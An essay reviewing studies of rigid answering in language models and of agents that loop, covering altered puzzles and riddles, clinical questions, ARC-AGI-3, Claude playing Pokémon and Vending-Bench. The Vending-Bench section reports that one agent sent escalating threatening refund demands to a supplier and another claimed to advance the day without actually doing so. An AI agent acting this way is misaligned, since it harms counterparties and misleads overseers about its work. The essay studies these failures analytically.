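A model may also give the old answer because the altered problem looks like a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 puzzles altered to be trivial. It mainly studied reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long series of steps before answering. In one puzzle, based on Fibonacci's question about how fast rabbits multiply, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there will never be any more rabbits. A reasoning model took this to mean "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence.

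A person who sees a famous puzzle with one odd word in it might also assume a typing error, and it can be helpful to answer the question the writer probably meant. Jang and colleagues accepted that this isn't wrong in itself, so they tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. On altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the best hint raised the model's score from 30 to 43 per cent. It scored 73 per cent on the unaltered problems, so suspicion of a misprint seems to explain only part of the difference.

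The problems themselves may explain some of the rest. Jang and colleagues print six of their altered mathematics problems with answers, and three of the six have something wrong with them. One asks for every *x* that satisfies

(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) / (*x*² − 1) = 2.

The answer key accepts both 3 and −1, but at −1 the fraction is 0/0, so only 3 is correct. Another uses each of the numbers 1 to 9 once in (*abc* − *def*)/*ghi*, requires the six numbers on top to be consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value. The key gives 1/36, but a smaller value is possible:

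(1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84.

The third problem asks for the least possible value of *a* + *b*. The other conditions fix *a* but allow *b* to be any number greater than 1, so there is no least value, because *b* can always be closer to 1. All three problems had passed an automatic check by another model and a review by a person with mathematical training.

When the answer key is wrong, models lose marks for correct answers, and this most affects the models that are best at mathematics. This could help explain the study's most surprising result, that reasoning models mostly did worse than similar models without long reasoning. But the difference also appeared on the trivial puzzles, where the answers are usually easy to check. Qwen3-32B solved 68 per cent of these with its reasoning switched off and 37 per cent with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73 to 53 per cent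 with reasoning on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66 per cent either way, so reasoning at length does not always lead a model back to the familiar answer.

Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short and made it answer at once. Its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 30 to 51 per cent, but its score on the ordinary ones fell from 73 to 29 per cent. A model that always stopped early would look more flexible on the altered problems but be much worse at mathematics.

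Impossible problems were also an issue in a better-known study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues. They made puzzles larger instead of changing the answer. As the puzzles grew, reasoning models' accuracy declined and then dropped to almost zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although the puzzles were getting harder. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' abilities.

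Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that many of the failures came from the test. In the larger river-crossing puzzles, the boat was too small for any solution to exist, and the models were marked wrong for not finding one. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, *n* discs take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Fifteen discs take at least 32,767, and a model that has to list them all may run out of space. In preliminary trials, several models did well when Lawsen asked instead for a program that would generate the moves.

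Lawsen's objection to the river crossings is decisive. The Hanoi result is harder to interpret, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. Neither version of the Hanoi test makes the familiar solution fail, so the dispute has little bearing on whether models keep using a solution after it stops working. It is more relevant to how easily a tester can blame the model for a fault in the test.

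### Doctors and models facing the same trap

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested models and five physicians on the same 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA. Each question combines a familiar cue with a detail that makes the usual response wrong. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a scan. But this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible and the right choice is to gather more information. The questions need only basic medical knowledge, and at least two of three physicians had to judge each one fair for a new medical graduate.

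The physicians averaged 66 per cent. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48 per cent. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, but the study did not appear in a journal until November 2025. Two months later, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reported that the result no longer held for the leading models. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the newer reasoning models given the questions, scored 75 per cent. Neither its score nor those of three other new models differed significantly from the physicians' average, which is uncertain because it comes from only five physicians.

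Kim and colleagues had made their questions public, so they might have been in a newer model's training data. Shidara and colleagues report no check for this. New questions of the same kind would distinguish better reasoning from remembered answers, but writing them takes work because each needs a detail that rules out the usual response without requiring specialist knowledge.

At least three of the five physicians were wrong on 20 of the 100 questions. Kim and colleagues considered whether these questions were faulty, and argued that an ambiguous or wrongly marked question should make a model's answers inconsistent, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of the 20 and reliably wrong on eight. This argument is weak, because a model that answers a wrongly marked question correctly every time will also look reliably wrong. They also read the eight questions that both the physicians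 and the model missed and found no general flaw, which is a better reason to trust the questions. Claude Opus 4.1 was later reliably right on 11 of the 20.

The physicians missed 34 per cent of the questions, although they presumably understood what a brain scan is for, so a model's wrong answers are only limited evidence that it lacks comprehension. Even if a system without comprehension missed every question, it would be only about 2.9 times (1 ÷ 0.34) as likely as a physician to give a wrong answer.

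Success on these questions may not carry over to other medical tasks. *MedEinst* (2026), a test in which models choose between possible diagnoses, reports that reasoning models still give habitual answers. Some miss the decisive evidence, and others argue at length for a wrong first guess.

### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that includes models from 2026 and a larger group of people. It took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply the day after he arrived.

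Nine models answered each riddle and each altered version ten times, and 100 people at Princeton University answered six questions each. The models got 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5 per cent right, compared with 50.5 per cent of the genuine ones.

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows how many riddles each model completed almost exactly, next to its scores.

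| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
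| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory of the original causes some of the errors, but recalling a riddle doesn't always lead to failure on the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, yet Claude solved about a third of the altered ones and Gemini solved 86 per cent. Gemini scored above the human average on both the original and altered riddles.

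People may have done much better than most of the models on the altered riddles partly because, like Luchins's unpractised participants, they had no habit to overcome. They solved only half of the genuine riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. People who had learned all 30 riddles the week before would be a closer match for the models. If they also said that the horse was called Sunday, the models' errors would look much more human.

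The wording of the questions may also have misled the models. Asking how a cowboy can arrive on Sunday and leave on Monday suggests that something needs explaining, and most questions of that form do have a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that expecting a trick may be statistically sensible, but a model should still check whether each question needs one. Given the same wording, people gave a trick answer to only 11.6 per cent of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7 per cent for the models.

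Some of the answers here are also debatable. One altered riddle reads "Railroad Crossing, look out for the cars" and asks whether you can spell that without any T's. The answer key gives "no" because the word "that" contains a T, and it classes this as the literal reading, but treating "that" as the word to spell is the trick in the original riddle. Fascendini and colleagues found that some altered riddles had sensible trick answers, so they accepted those in their main scoring. The models still did much worse on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, whether or not these answers were accepted.

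The test conditions favoured the people over the models. Each model had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that none used extended reasoning. The people had no time limit. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) suggests that the lack of extended reasoning could matter. It compares models' scores on famous probability puzzles with their scores on versions that hide the familiar wording. Scores were more than 20 per cent lower on average on the altered versions, and the models that did not reason step by step did worst.

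One of its puzzles alters the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better to switch. In the altered version, the contestant does better to stay. If step-by-step reasoning helps with puzzles like this, the riddle scores may overstate how rigid some models are in ordinary use. Jang and colleagues found the opposite with older models, so the riddles would have to be repeated with reasoning switched on to find out.

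### Games without instructions

An altered puzzle tests whether a model can drop an answer it knows. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs public tests of machine reasoning, released *ARC-AGI-3* to test what a model does when it has no answer to start with. The test is a set of small interactive environments that resemble simple video games but come without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments.

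Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models at the time, at 0.50 per cent. In July the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model. A conclusion in March that language models couldn't adapt to an unfamiliar task would have needed reconsidering within six months. The foundation uses unpublished environments for these scores, so models can't have just memorised published solutions. Developers could still have trained their models on similar games, which would make the environments more familiar than they were in March.

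The score of 62.7 per cent came from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier events available to the model when it chooses its next move. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models because it does not depend on each company's own software.

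The difference of 37 percentage points makes it harder to infer a lack of comprehension from failure. A player without a useful record of what it has tried may repeat a mistake it could have learned from, which is why the mechanical wasp needed a log. Failure on the Standard harness may therefore result from how the software handles the record, and success on the other harness is due to both the model and its software.

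A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't guarantee that a model will give up a familiar answer when a detail changes. The games have no famous solutions to resist, so they don't test for the error that made Claude Opus 4.6 fail most of the altered riddles, which was giving clever answers to plain questions. None of the altered-task studies described here included GPT-6 Astra. Finding out whether it has the same weakness would require writing new riddles without tricks, checking the answers carefully, and giving the riddles to both the model and people who know the originals.

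## AI agents that repeat themselves in use

AI agents work for hours or weeks at a time, so they can show what a model does when an answer keeps failing, which a single reply to an altered riddle can't. Some have repeated an action hundreds of times before anything stopped them. The best-known cases come from two projects of early 2025, one where agents played a video game and one where they ran a simulated vending machine.

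### Laps of a cave

After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an employee began streaming the model's attempts to play Pokémon Red, a game in which the player explores a map and uses captured creatures to win battles. Before each action, the model wrote an analysis of the situation, often several paragraphs long. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) describes the early runs.

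On the second run Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few levels. It went in circles, inched along solid walls looking for exits and tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* reported that Claude got out when it found the right ladder. Later in the run it needed to talk to a character called Bill, but it kept walking in circles and entering the same buildings, and the organisers abandoned the run at 35,000 actions.

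In the third run, Claude spent 69 hours around the same cave because of a mistake about the map. Route 4, the road to the next city, has a stretch on each side of Mt. Moon, and Claude kept looking for a way through on the near side, where there isn't one. Whenever it wandered into the cave and made progress towards the far exit, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to the near side. A viewer commenting on Bradshaw's post put its chances of breaking out of this "delusion" at "basically zero", but Claude reached the city soon afterwards. Another viewer said that a second copy of Claude, which the harness used as a critic, had spotted the loop.

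Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* described the same fainting as one of the model's more novel solutions for escaping the cave. Both descriptions are partly true. Fainting does get a player out of Mt. Moon, and a person with the same wrong idea of the map might try it. The wasp in the Sphex story repeats a check she has already made, whereas Claude was attempting something impossible by a method that made sense given its mistake. Oddly, days of failure did little to correct that mistake.

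People get stuck in this game too. In the comments, Sam Marks recalled that at eight or nine he couldn't leave the first room, because the player has to stand on a carpet and press "down" to exit. Bradshaw replied that people are much better at getting unstuck. That is probably true, but neither had a recording of a child playing under the same conditions to compare.

### A vending machine left to run

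*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and every model had runs that went wrong. The trouble often began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. It then treated the error as a crisis, although checking again later would have solved the problem.

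In the worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini, the model wrote that it was advancing to the next day but didn't call the tool that would have done so. It made no valid tool call for the remaining 1,300 or so messages of the run. About half of those messages were the same reminder from the harness to continue by using the tools. The reminder didn't identify the error.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then emailed the supplier every day to demand a refund. It shortened its deadlines from thirty days to one second, and the daily fee used up its funds. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and did nothing useful for more than 800 messages. Then, while writing a story about itself, it noticed the date on an old email, realized that the goods had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales. Backlund and Petersson would have missed this recovery if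 they had stopped the run at message 1,000.

One variation removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Sales didn't rise, and the model seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Waiting no longer cost it money directly, so the repetition is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be in an agent that was losing money.

Counts of repeated steps need to be interpreted with similar care. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) sorted the failures of agents that carry out investigations, using a list of failure types from the University of California, Berkeley. Repeating earlier steps without progress was the most common failure in all three models tested, with 86 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But with Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones. Runs with repetition therefore succeeded more often than runs without it, and some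 repetition may just be part of exploring.

### Why one repeat leads to another

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far, and the surrounding software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the favourite. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance to restating a fact and 40 per cent to trying a new step. At a temperature of 1, the software uses these chances as they stand. At 0.2 it raises each to the fifth power and rescales them, so the chance of restating the fact becomes

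0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.88.

When restating a fact is more probable than taking a new step, an agent running at temperature zero (greedy decoding) always restates the fact. If the same choice keeps coming up with the same probabilities, the agent never takes the new step.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often openly available reasoning models loop on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and a model of the same family with 32 billion looped in 37 per cent. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30 per cent, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned from, looped in 4 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B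 looped more on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent).

In one answer, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating a rule about how to form two-letter words and never got back to the problem. Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text up to the start of the final loop, and QwQ-32B continued without looping. The text therefore didn't force the repetition, which happened because the smaller model had learned too little about what to do next.

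To see how this could happen, they trained small models on walks through a simple network. From a starting point the walker reaches a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples it takes the right path 70 per cent of the time and returns to the start 30 per cent of the time. A model that can't learn which path is right spreads the 70 per cent over all five, so each gets 14 per cent. Going back to the start, at 30 per cent, is now the single most likely move, and greedy decoding chooses it again and again. More generally, if the easy move has probability *p* and the right move is indistinguishable from *n* − 1 others, each of the *n* gets

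(1 − *p*) / *n*,

and the model goes back whenever this is less than *p*. The trained model reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of greedy trials, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent.

Pipis and colleagues found that the model's probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins, but that the probability of continuing the loop rises each time the text repeats. The model may learn this from a few training passages that repeat a line many times. When one in every thousand training walks did nothing but loop, the small model learned to keep looping once it had started, with a probability that rose towards 1.

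A loop is much harder to escape if each repeat makes the next one more likely. In an invented example, a model has a 50 per cent chance of leaving a loop at every repeat, so only about one loop in a thousand lasts beyond ten repeats. If the chance instead starts at 50 per cent and halves each time, about 29 per cent of loops never end. A wasp's urge to go below may weaken each time she acts on it, in which case the fortieth visit, unlike the fortieth repeat in this second model, brings her closer to stopping.

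An agent's past actions are part of the text it reads, so they may have a similar effect. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played Pokémon Blue. When the agent's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google called this observation anecdotal and gave no count.

### Five steps of memory and a loop of eight

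A harness can also hide a loop from the agent by discarding old steps to save space. Suppose an agent in a cave takes eight different steps, A to H, that bring it back to where it began, and the harness shows it only the last five. Back at the start, it sees D, E, F, G and H. It has no sign that it has done A before, so it does A again and then sees E, F, G, H and A. However many laps it makes, it always sees five different steps.

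From the second lap on, the model gets the same text at the same point of every lap. With greedy decoding it will therefore make the same choice, and the loop will last until something outside it changes. If it has a 1 per cent chance of doing something else at each step, its chance of leaving during any lap is

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7 per cent,

and it will take 100 steps on average to leave. It is no more likely to leave on the twentieth lap than on the second. With eight steps in view, it could at least see that it did A one lap ago. It would need sixteen to compare two whole laps.

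This resembles a viewer's remark that Claude 3.7's short-term memory in Mt. Moon didn't come close to lasting one lap. But Backlund and Petersson found that a longer memory isn't always better. When they ran GPT-4o mini with the last 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens in view, the agents with more memory did worse. Models also didn't generally stop selling when their memory filled up and old messages began to drop out. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 51 days after that point and Claude 3.5 Haiku 24 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. At least in the vending machine test, a mistake about a delivery explains more of the failures than forgetting does.

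### Notes, detectors and changed training

An agent that can see only five steps could write "tried A, came back to the start" in a file that the harness keeps. Claude had such files, with mixed results. It wrote in one note that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a wall, yet it tried the wall again whenever it came near. The organisers added a better memory system after the second run, and Bradshaw quotes a friend who thought it improved navigation. But on the third run, Claude wrongly concluded that it had finished Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the route.

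A false note can make an agent's repetition worse. *On getting unstuck* describes how versions of Claude wrote down guesses and then treated them as facts. This diagnosis came from asking Claude Opus 4.7, which is an unreliable way to learn why a model failed, but the diagnosis agrees with what viewers saw on the stream.

A loop detector works from outside the model. For the agent in the cave, the harness could keep the whole log and compare the last eight steps with the eight before them, which would reveal the loop after sixteen steps. It would also have to try other lengths, because the length of a loop isn't known in advance. A rule that checks for three identical tool calls in a row would miss this loop. A search for identical messages would also have missed Haiku's emails, because the threats kept changing.

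A second model can check for repetition that isn't exact. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the harness for Pokémon Blue, in which another copy of Gemini criticised the player's performance every 25 turns. The harness also replaced the list of past actions with a summary every 100 turns, which would remove much of the text that encourages repetition. The description doesn't compare results with and without either feature. A cruder remedy is to clear the whole context by starting a new conversation, as the reply suggested when Maqwr complained about Google's coding agent in *Gemini sometimes breaks down, writes spam text and can no longer recover*.

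Pipis and colleagues found that loops largely disappeared in real models at higher temperatures, but small models still wrote longer answers than large ones. In a version of the network task whose training walks sometimes tried a wrong path, randomness at a temperature of 1 got a model out of its loop, but the model still hadn't learned where to go. It needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

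Changing the training examples worked better in another version of the task, where the walker had to try the five paths in turn. With greedy decoding, a model trained on random choices entered its most-visited path nearly 12 times on average and reached the goal 44 per cent of the time. Pipis and colleagues then made the walker in the training examples slightly less likely to choose a path it had already visited. A model trained on these examples never repeated a path and always reached the goal. Nobody has shown that an equally small change would work for a language model in ordinary use, where "the same path" is much harder to define.

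### An agent with a watcher

If the critic did get Claude out of Mt. Moon, the harness as a whole detected a repetition and ended it, showing the two abilities Hofstadter asked for. The copy of Claude playing the game had done neither by itself. But the critic was also Claude, so the model seems to have been able to recognise the loop when instructed to look for problems. In von Bülow's terms, leaving was technically easy for Claude, because it would have left if it had represented its situation differently.

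Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes a more one-sided case from September 2026. Jev isn't a language model and can only pick from a list of options. It walked into one shut entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes. Claude Opus 5 monitored the log and changed the options or their wording when Jev got stuck, and viewers sent in tips. The record of changes to the harness had 474 entries, most of them pairing a failure with a correction. Jev finished the game, but the corrections were in the list it chose from, so without a helper it might well have walked into an unfamiliar shut door just as many times.

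To test whether the agent had become less sphexish or had only been given a watcher, an experimenter could remove the watcher and give the agent a new loop of the same kind. If it left sooner than before, because of its notes or further training, it would have become less sphexish. If it took just as long, only the watcher had been helping. A dependable watcher may be enough for someone who just wants the game finished, though a watcher can also get stuck, which begins Hofstadter's regress. People rely on outside help too, but the woman who puts her alarm clock across the room has noticed her own habit and chosen the remedy, whereas an Anthropic employee set up the critic for Claude.

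### Whether newer models loop less

Claude finished Pokémon Red in 2026, after successive models had tried for more than a year. *On getting unstuck* attributes this to gradual improvement in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision. It adds that Claude "still got stuck a lot", for example spending three days wandering around one city and four days trying to cut through the roof of a building.

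The harness improved along with the model. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes changes to the harness for Opus 4.7, including one that made running away from random battles quicker. In the discussion, a reader asked whether earlier models would do better with the new harness, and the reply was that Pokémon is "not a rigorous benchmark" because a game takes too long and costs too much to run. Comparisons between companies' models are harder still. *Claude plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* points out that similar projects with other models use harnesses that give significantly more help.

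The game is decent evidence that newer versions of Claude, with their newer harnesses, get out of loops that would have ended a run in 2025. It doesn't show how much less often they enter loops, because each version played only a few long games and people are more likely to write about an agent stuck on a roof for four days than about one that walked straight through a cave. Someone with access to the harness could run a much shorter test by starting each model twenty times from a saved game at the entrance to Mt. Moon, with the critic on and off, and counting how many times it circles the cave.

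Business simulations are easier to repeat, and Vending-Bench has a successor that lasts a simulated year. But the results of these tests mainly show how much money the agent makes. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another such simulation, warns that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. In the original Vending-Bench, o3-mini came second on average, ahead of the one person who tried the task, but even in its most profitable run it spent long periods doing nothing but waiting for the next day.
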